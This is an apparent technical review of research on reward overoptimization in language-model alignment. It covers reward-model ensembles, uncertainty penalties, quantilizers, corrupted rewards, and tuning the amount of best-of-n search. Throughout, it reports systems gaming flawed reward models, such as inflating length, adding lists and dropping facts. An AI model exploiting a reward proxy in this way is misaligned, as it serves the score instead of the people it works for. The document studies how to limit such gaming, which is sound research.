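Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao's method of treating a large reward model's score as the true value. They flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, then trained five small reward models on the same data. They ranked drafts by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest score, or by the mean minus λ times the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-score rule acts much like a lower confidence bound with a fixed coefficient.

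The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 drafts, or 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when drafts were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were chosen by its lowest score or with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models with noisy labels, and up to about 30% higher with noise-free labels. Most reasonable values of λ worked well.

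Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when training used their mean, but rose only about 20% under a variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the search among answers on which the reward models agreed, but some overoptimization occurred even among those answers.

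Yang and colleagues also tested up to 12,500 drafts, using their Bayesian estimate and a fixed penalty coefficient. The penalty considerably reduced overoptimization. It also lowered the winning score by more as the number of drafts grew, because the selected answers were more uncertain. Such a margin grows with the search without retuning, although it may not grow enough.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using mostly human-labelled data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 drafts more than half the time.

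When a single reward model was used to select summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unselected one 85.3% of the time. Ranking by the mean score of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% when they also differed in pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean as a safety margin usually made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging.

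Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that whole ensembles rewarded during reinforcement learning. About 50% of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length, and those rewarded for factual consistency lost numerical details. The ensembles did not prevent this because their members all rewarded the same features. They suggest that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are accurate.

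The kind of label error may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular feature, but human labels can contain a consistent preference that every reward model learns. In the Reddit data, for example, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement among reward models measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose that each of J reward models makes an error with two independent parts, one common to all the models, with variance c², and one of its own, with variance d². Averaging shrinks only the second part, so the mean score's error has variance c² + d²/J. The average disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is d² × (J − 1)/J,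 which does not depend on c².

Suppose two panels each have five models, and every model has a total error variance of 1. In the first panel, 90% of that variance is common to all five models, so their mean score has an error variance of 0.92 and the models' disagreement is 0.08. In the second, none is common, so the mean has an error variance of 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.80. A penalty on disagreement would be ten times larger for the second panel, even though its mean is far more accurate.

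Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If five models all give a draft a 4, the draft may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 1 and all five scores may be 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or an exact check. If that evidence is itself noisy, subtracting the same rating from every model's score creates what looks like a shared error. Comparing two outside measures with independent errors removes this effect.

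*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the results of optimising its mean score under a KL penalty approach those of optimising the average reward model that the training process would produce. If that average is biased, adding models only reproduces the bias more exactly.

Their bound also suggests that stronger search requires a larger ensemble to average out the independent errors that remain. With scores between −1 and 1, strengthening the search by halving the KL coefficient from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the worst-case bound by about 15. Averaging reduces these errors with the square root of the number of models, so offsetting the increase would take about 220 times as many models. The number needed in practice may be much smaller.

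### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with two networks, which takes less computation than an ensemble. The target network is the first ten layers of a frozen reward model. The predictor is a separate, lighter network that receives the same text and learns to output the same features. They train the predictor on answers that a 3-billion-parameter language model wrote to GSM8K training questions, without needing to know which answers are right. The uncertainty of a new answer is the squared distance between the two networks' outputs.

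The tests used up to n = 512 drafts on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. All three used the same predictor, so the last two also measure how well it transfers to unfamiliar questions. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Uncertainty alone |
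|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty raised peak accuracy and reduced the later decline on every benchmark, but some decline remained, including a 7.5-point drop on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical draft worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score.

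Part of the gain seems to come from formatting. The instructions for GSM8K require the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out answers that don't follow it. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer without the required format from first among 1,000 drafts to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

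The quality of the uncertainty estimate was also hard to judge from training. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture reproduced its features about twice as accurately as lighter predictors did, but gave lower accuracy at n = 512 (78% to 80%, versus 81% to 82%). They probably did worse because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers, which then no longer stood out. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength.

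Yu and colleagues also combined the penalty with chi-squared regularisation, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws a random number of candidates. The combinations were about as stable as the penalty alone.

### Does the best coefficient rise with n?

Yu and colleagues put the reward and the uncertainty on a common scale and varied the weight on uncertainty from 0, which uses only the reward, to 1, which uses only the uncertainty. If the reward gets the remaining weight, a weight of w corresponds to a penalty coefficient of λ = w/(1 − w). The GSM8K results were:

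| Weight on uncertainty | Corresponding λ | Accuracy at best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | reward ignored | 81.3% | 79.8% |

A penalty weight that is too low does more harm when the search is large. Using 0.2 instead of 0.8 loses 2.6 points at the best n but 8.5 points at n = 512. This suggests that a designer who is unsure of the right weight should choose a higher one for a large search.

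That does not mean the best weight rises with n. Yu and colleagues kept the weight fixed as n grew and did not analyse whether the best weight changes. They tested every weight at ten values of n from 1 to 512, and report that 0.6 to 0.8 worked best at most of those values. Using uncertainty alone was slightly too cautious at small n, which may mean the best weight rises with n. But a weight of 0.8 beat it by 0.8 points at the best n and by 1.2 points at n = 512, which suggests the opposite.

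The tested weights are also too far apart to settle the question. Moving from a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies λ by 2.7, but in the earlier example with exact and noisy candidates, the required λ less than doubled between 16 and 1,000 candidates per group. An increase that small could easily fall between two tested weights.

### When a fixed coefficient is enough

Yu and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty coefficient works for any number of drafts in a simplified linear model. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Some directions in this space are familiar and the rest are not. True value depends only on the familiar directions, which the reward model scores perfectly. Its error comes entirely from the unfamiliar ones and is at most b × u, where u is the size of the answer's unfamiliar part and b is how sensitive the reward model is to that part.

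The theorem allows for an approximate uncertainty estimate, but the argument is simplest when the estimate equals u. With λ = b, the deduction is at least as large as the error, so an answer's penalised score never exceeds its true value. Suppose the best draft in the pool has true value v, error e and unfamiliar part u. Its penalised score is v + e − bu. The winner's penalised score is at least this high, and the winner's true value is higher still or equal. Therefore

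loss from not picking the best draft ≤ bu − e

Which draft is best depends only on the familiar directions, so that draft's error averages zero and the expected loss is at most b times the average u, regardless of n. The averaging step requires the familiar and unfamiliar parts to be independent, which the theorem does not state as an assumption.

Suppose there is one unfamiliar direction, b is 1, and true values and errors are both standard normal. The bound is then 0.80 for any n. Best-of-n without a penalty loses 0.52 on average with 16 drafts and 0.95 with 1,000, and its loss keeps growing. But the true value of the draft it selects still rises with n, so the penalty has an advantage in this model, but the model doesn't reproduce the falls in accuracy seen in the experiments.

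The fixed coefficient is enough here because the uncertainty estimate limits how large the error can be. An answer can have a larger error only if its unfamiliar part is large enough to account for it, and the deduction grows with that part. The example with exact and noisy candidates is different. Every noisy score there has the same uncertainty, which measures only the typical error, while the largest error in the pool grows with n. Ensembles and Bayesian approximations also estimate the typical error, so a guarantee that covers every draft needs a coefficient that grows with n. Coste's results suggest that good average performance may not need one, at least up to 12,500 drafts.

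### Wrong answers that look familiar

The linear model assumes that the reward model is exact in familiar directions, which rules out answers that are both wrong and familiar, but real systems can produce them. Suppose a wrong answer scores 3.0 with an estimated uncertainty of 0.1, and a right answer scores 2.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The wrong answer wins without a penalty, and increasing λ widens its lead, from 0.4 points at λ = 0 to 0.8 points at λ = 4.

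Selecting the highest penalised score favours answers whose reward is too high, but it also favours answers whose uncertainty estimate is too low. Suppose 1% of drafts have a flaw that earns them a very high score. The uncertainty estimate is high enough to eliminate 99% of these, but the other 1% look familiar and beat every sound draft. The winner is then flawed this often:

| Drafts (n) | Without penalty | With penalty |
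|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

The penalty lets the system draw 100 times as many drafts at the same risk, but it does not make unlimited search safe. Raising λ would not help, because the remaining flawed answers have low estimated uncertainty. To keep the risk at 1% while increasing n from 100 to 10,000, the designer would need an uncertainty estimate that misses one flaw in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

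A search that learns from earlier scores could find such answers faster than random sampling. Afrin and Shihab extend their limits on overstatement to these searches, but only if each new candidate's errors still average zero and stay within the assumed spread, given everything the search has already observed. A search breaks this condition if it learns which features the reward models overrate and then proposes more answers with those features.

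Outside checks are also more informative on answers the search has selected than on random drafts. In the example with the penalty, checking 200 random drafts has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that looks familiar. Checking the winners of 200 searches, each over 1,000 drafts, would find about 19 such flaws.

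## What can be guaranteed by limiting the search itself?

A penalty on uncertain answers fails when a wrong answer looks familiar. A quantilizer does not need to detect such answers. It ranks the base policy's options by the learned objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer built on typical human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

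### The bound on hidden cost

Call the amount by which an option's proxy score exceeds its true value its hidden cost, and suppose that this is never negative. A quantilizer makes options in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as under the base policy and never picks the others, so no density ratio exceeds 1/q. Adding up over all options,

expected cost = sum of (new probability × cost) ≤ sum of (base probability/q × cost) = base policy's expected cost/q

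Suppose one option in 10,000 does 1 unit of harm and the rest do none. The base policy's expected harm is 0.0001, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 100 times that, or 0.01. It reaches that limit if every harmful option scores in the top 1%, and its expected harm is zero if they all score lower.

Under best-of-n, the density ratio can't exceed n, so the same proof limits the expected cost to n times the base policy's, and n corresponds roughly to 1/q. The online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. If scores are standard normal, the best of 100 drafts scores 2.51 on average, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 2.67 under the same cost bound. Best-of-100 does slightly worse because 37% of sets of 100 drafts contain nothing from the top 1%.

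The two methods differ more when cheaper computation allows more drafts. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10 of 1,000 drafts, or from the top 10,000 of a million. In a pool of N drafts, each draft has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked. An option with base probability p appears N × p times on average, so its chance of being picked is at most p/q, whatever N is. The cost bound therefore stays at 100 times the base policy's cost, while for best-of-n it rises from 1,000 times to a million times.

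### Why no other rule can promise more

Suppose the designer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k under the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem that a quantilizer with a suitable q then offers the best guarantee. In the worst case for any selection rule, all the hidden cost lies on the option whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor relative to the base policy. The rule's expected cost is then k times that factor, which is its largest density ratio. For a given cap on this ratio, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

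A designer can then choose q by subtracting the worst possible cost from the average score. For standard normal scores and k = 0.0001, the results are:

| q | Average score | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.001 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.01 | 2.66 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.1 | 3.27 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 | 2.96 |
| 0.00001 | 4.48 | 10 | −5.52 |

The guarantee peaks at about 3.36, when q is near 0.0004. The best q depends on k and on how the scores are distributed, so having a faster computer is no reason to change it.

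Huang and colleagues arrived at a different rule, the chi-squared penalty, because they assumed a limit on the root-mean-square error, which restricts rare, enormous errors more than a limit on the average cost does.

### Where the guarantee is weak

The bound is only as good as the base policy, and k is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one option in 10,000 is harmful, a tester would have to check about 30,000 options and find none harmful. If costs have no upper limit, even that is not enough. Testers would almost certainly never see an option that comes up once in a billion draws, but if it does 10 million units of harm, it adds 0.01 to the base policy's expected cost. With q = 0.01, it could add one unit to the quantilizer's expected cost.

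*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base policy to the extent that it is more powerful. If the base policy produces a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, q must be about one in a billion to make such plans likely, and the bound on expected harm then grows a billionfold. The bound does grow this much, but the actual expected harm does so only if harmful options are concentrated at the top of the ranking. If they are spread evenly over the scores, it does not grow at all. The same essay points out that quantilizers need a lot of computation. Finding an option in the top billionth takes about a billion draws. A comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

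The guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. In Carey's analysis, if options can be better than their scores by as much as c, the guarantee falls by c × (1/q − 1), because hidden benefits among ordinary options can offset large costs among the top ones. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.1, it falls by 9.9 points.

If no option's hidden cost exceeds c but benefits are unlimited, the benefits could mask a cost of c on every option in the top fraction. A quantilizer then guarantees only its average score minus c. Plain maximisation guarantees more, the highest score minus c. Imitating the base policy guarantees the average base score minus k, which may be better still. If costs are also unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

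Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat maximisers in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and these were approximations trained on few examples. The top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games.

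### Harm that builds up over repeated choices

A cap on how much the search can raise the probability of each choice may not keep the probability of a harmful sequence low. Suppose a base policy makes 20 yes-or-no decisions by coin flip, and one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences does harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each step picks whichever answer scores higher. If the scores favour the harmful sequence at every step, the quantilizer produces it every time, even though it at most doubles the probability of any single answer. A quantilizer with the same q that chose once among whole sequences would produce the harmful one with a probability of at most 2 in 1,048,576.

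To keep the ratio for the whole sequence below 100, a designer who limits each of the 20 steps separately can allow a ratio of only 1.26 per step, which means drawing from the top 79% each time. The limit on each step therefore has to tighten as the number of linked decisions grows, but q can stay the same when a single decision has more candidates.

Tightening is unnecessary if the harm adds up. When 20 unrelated decisions each carry their own cost, doubling the probability of any option at most doubles the expected total. Vanessa Kosoy's extension of quantilizers to sequential decisions similarly assumes that the hidden cost accumulates as the system moves from one situation to the next. The relevant ratio then compares how often the system and the base policy reach a situation and take a given action there, rather than how likely each is to produce a whole sequence. The assumption rules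 out cases like the harmful sequence of coin flips, where every step is harmless by itself.

### Choosing among corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe false rewards in some situations, such as a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction f of the situations, or states, are corrupt. The paper's quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

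They assume that good states are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. Corrupt states then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of the choices. Even if these are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is largest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². Compared with a perfect choice, the agent loses at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, but it can lose 0.53 if 10% are.

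Only the fraction of corrupt states appears in the formula, so an agent that explores ten times as many states can keep the same threshold if that fraction doesn't change. If the wider search reaches places where corruption is more common, the threshold has to fall. Raising the fraction from 0.1% to 10% lowers the best threshold, δ, from 0.97 to 0.68.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent that maximises expected true reward under a prior can lose nearly everything, even when few states are corrupt. If nothing in its data distinguishes corrupt states from sound ones, it settles on the state that looks best under its prior, which may be corrupt. This result is consistent with the Bayesian argument for a fixed rule because it concerns the worst environment, while the Bayesian argument concerns the average over the prior. Random choice helps only in the worst case, and Everitt and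 colleagues acknowledge that it would gain nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

It also matters whether the agent chooses at random among actions or among high-reward states. Suppose one action leads to a sound state worth almost 1, while 99 others lead to the same corrupt state, which appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. Picking an action at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while picking one of the two states at random does so half the time. For tasks where an agent can't stay in one place, Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizer that chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They say it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

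Better information can remove the need to limit the search. An agent can work out the true rewards if it can learn about each state from a state known to be uncorrupted, or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Quantilizers assume a base policy of known quality. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when a highly capable agent, with no limit on its search, maximises a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. In their model, a designer gives the agent some information about the true objective, and the agent builds a proxy from it. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected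 proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best policy that uses no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is a policy that maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world in ways that nobody would want. They call performance catastrophic if its average true value falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines.

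Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true objective to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D/a

Here a is the attainability, the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that average is highest. D is the KL divergence between two coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The second lands heads with a probability equal to the average true value from pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so supplying that much information through comparisons alone would take billions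 of them.

A simplified case shows where the division by a comes from. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being safe. The outcomes are randomly divided into 1,000 groups, and the environment makes one random group attainable. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. Because the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Raising the chance that a group's top outcome is safe from 1% to 90% takes at least 5.5 bits. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the total is about 5,500 bits. If 95% of policies lead to safe outcomes, a random policy exceeds that 90% without any information about which outcomes are safe.

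### Does the bound apply to real objectives?

Like the model of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem treats the true values of different outcomes as independent, which leaves out generalisation. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, and rewards are independent across categories. The formula stays the same, except that *a* becomes the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a category.

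They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of alternatives. The argument is plausible for narrow categories, such as nearly identical program logs, but weaker for broad ones, such as "the software works and nobody loses data", which an agent can usually achieve in some way. If a category is attainable half the time, the requirement in the earlier example drops from 2.3 billion bits to about 5. The theorem shows that an objective that generalises poorly is dangerous under unlimited optimisation, but it does not establish how poorly real objectives generalise.

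The other important assumption is that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the case with 1,000 groups, a designer who could first see which group was attainable would need to convey about 5.5 bits instead of 5,500. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual learning of preferences could similarly reduce the information the designer must convey. The designer could correct the agent while watching it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

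### Some optimisation is better than none

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weak proxy can still be useful to an agent that optimises it gently. The agent starts from an even mix of the best uninformed policies and maximises λ times the expected proxy score minus the KL divergence from that mix. At λ = 0 it keeps the mix, and as λ grows it approaches full maximisation. They show that for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a λ above zero that together beat the uninformed baseline, provided only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

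The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. A small η keeps the information low. As λ rises from zero, the agent shifts probability towards policies with high proxy scores. The true value initially increases at a rate of η times its variance among the starting policies. With η = 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, that rate is 0.025 per unit of λ. Because the rate is positive, some small λ must increase the true value.

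Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law", but the theorem does not establish how large λ can safely be or how much the agent gains. It also concerns a proxy designed for the proof, so a real proxy with biased errors might make things worse from the start. Still, the limit on λ protects the agent in the theorem even though that agent knows its environment perfectly. A developer can therefore restrict how far an agent moves from its starting policies without restricting how much it knows or computes.

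### When the base policy only imitates people

Developers often keep a system close to a model that predicts human behaviour, expecting this to stop the system from doing things people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to such a model can be much less safe than staying close to the people themselves. A Bayesian imitator averages over many possible models of a person. In an unfamiliar situation, there is little evidence about what the person would do, so the imitator assigns some probability to actions the person would never take.

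Suppose an imitator of a person gives a probability of one in 1,000 to a harmful action that the person would never take. A system that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The system's KL divergence from the person would be infinite. The quantilizer's bound has the same weakness. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the imitator could take the harmful action 10% of the time, whereas one based on the person would never take it.

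The remedy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is to replace the principle "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". It does this with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. If three such models put the probability at 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities of all the actions then usually add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

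With high probability, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A KL penalty toward the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one toward the person, and a cap on density ratios relative to the imitator would also limit them relative to the person. In unfamiliar situations, however, plausible models of the person may disagree so much that the imitator gives hardly any action a substantial probability. There may then be no policy close to the imitator, in which case the system has to keep asking for help. Harder search doesn't require a stricter cap with this method, but a system that enters more unfamiliar situations will need more human supervision.

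## How can the right amount of search be found before deployment?

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the average hidden cost under the base policy, which is hard to measure. A designer who can find out the true value of some answers can instead measure directly how true value changes with search, and choose the setting where it peaks. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues develop this approach in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They call this setting, beyond which overoptimization begins, the hacking threshold.

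In one of their examples, scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a draft with score x has a true value proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that the maximum is 1. True value rises until the score reaches about 0.92, then falls to zero at a score of 1. Under best-of-n, the average true value is 0.19 with one draft, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

### When is there a single peak?

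Let u be an answer's percentile in the score ranking, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at that percentile. Weighting Q(u) by the density ratio under best-of-n gives the average true value of the winner:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Khalaf and colleagues state that, as search gets stronger, average true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Their theorem assumes that true value is bounded and that stronger search always shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores. Best-of-n satisfies both conditions.

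The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the right answers are those that score between the 50th and 80th percentiles and those that score above the 99th. Best-of-n is then right 31% of the time with one draft, 42% with 3, 18% with 15 and 63% with 100, so accuracy rises, falls and then rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the search setting.

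In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a correct version for best-of-n, in which V(n) changes direction no more often than Q(u) does. An extra draft matters only if it beats the current winner. The chance that the first n drafts all fall below percentile u and the next one lands above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of adding a 100th draft therefore depends mostly on how true value changes around the 99th percentile. If Q(u) has a single peak, extra drafts never help again once they stop helping, so a designer can safely stop at the first decline.

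Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true value can change as search increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. An eventual fall is inevitable only if true value decreases with the score at the very top of the ranking. Their theorem, which they call the "inevitability of reward hacking", therefore does not imply that every reward model fails under enough search.

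### Three settings to tune

In best-of-n, the setting is n itself, which also determines the cost.

Soft best-of-n has a second setting, the temperature. Each candidate's weight is exp(κ × score), where κ is the inverse of the temperature, so a larger κ means stronger selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed κ and bounded scores, the average score approaches that of the target policy under a KL penalty as n grows. The relative shortfall is at most M/(M + n), where M depends on κ and the distribution of scores. With uniformly distributed scores and κ = 5, M is about 4, so the shortfall is at most 4% with 100 candidates, and adding more hardly strengthens the selection.

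Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson, in which the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates that many drafts plus one, and returns the highest-scoring draft. The chance that all the drafts fall below percentile x is x × exp(−μ(1 − x)). Unlike n, μ can vary continuously. For any given average percentile, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. This is only a small improvement over best-of-n, which needs about 1.413 nats to reach an average percentile of 0.91, compared with 1.408 for best-of-Poisson.

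### The HedgeTune procedure

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm from the same paper, starts with a sample of base-policy answers, each with a proxy score and a true value. The true values can come from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that is too expensive to use on every draft, in which case the tuning inherits that judge's errors. The algorithm then converts the proxy scores to percentiles and calculates how fast average true value changes with the setting. For best-of-n, this slope is proportional to

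∫ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n − 1) du

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, because a larger n moves probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones. At n = 10, the boundary is near the 90th percentile. HedgeTune searches numerically for the n at which the slope is zero and rounds it to a whole number.

Soft best-of-n has no such simple formula, so HedgeTune simulates many pools of n candidates. It then finds the κ at which the covariance between true value and percentile, computed under the selection probabilities, averages zero across the pools. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this calculation can be numerically unstable.

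Suppose a designer has 20 labelled answers to a question. In order of score, the lowest ten are wrong, the next nine are right and the top one is wrong. If the system draws n of these 20 at random, the highest-scoring one is right unless all n come from the lowest ten or the draw includes the top answer. This gives the exact accuracy for each n:

| Drafts (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 66% |
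| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 0% |

HedgeTune uses the sample to represent the whole base policy, with 5% of answers in the faulty top group. Accuracy is then 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, whose slope is zero at n = 4.06, so HedgeTune also gives n = 4. Gui and colleagues calculate the full curve from the labelled pool, as in the table. This is safer than looking only for a point where the slope is zero, which could be a minimum.

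### What the experiments found

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true values. Their proxy matched these scores except at the top, where it reversed their order. They measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%. With about 50 drafts or more, soft best-of-n with the best κ did about 10% better on this measure than ordinary best-of-n, even when only the top 5% were reversed.

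They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, with and without 25% label noise. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. True value fell more with noisy labels and with less training data. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen κ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat. For some proxies, true value fell from the start, so a single answer was best. For others, it stayed flat or fell at first and rose only at large n, so a designer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the improvement. The paper does not describe testing the chosen settings on separate prompts, so these results show how much tuning could gain but leave open how well a tuned setting transfers to new prompts.

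### When does a softer choice help?

Aminian and colleagues derive a bound on the regret of soft best-of-n relative to a policy that always gives a truly best answer. With unlimited candidates, it is

regret ≤ √E × (√C₁ + √C₂) + log(C₁)/κ

Here C₁ is one divided by the base policy's probability of giving a truly best answer, and C₂ is the same for a top-scoring answer. E measures the reward model's error, and grows with κ from the mean squared error at κ = 0 towards the largest squared error on any answer. For ordinary best-of-n, the last term disappears, but E takes its largest value.

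They conclude that softening the choice gives a better bound when the reduction in E outweighs the last term, which can happen if a few errors are much larger than the rest. They also conclude that softening only adds the last term if the scores are exact. The second conclusion is sound, but the first relies on a loose bound for best-of-n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, best-of-n satisfies the same bound with the ordinary mean squared error as E, and this bound is never worse than the one for soft best-of-n.

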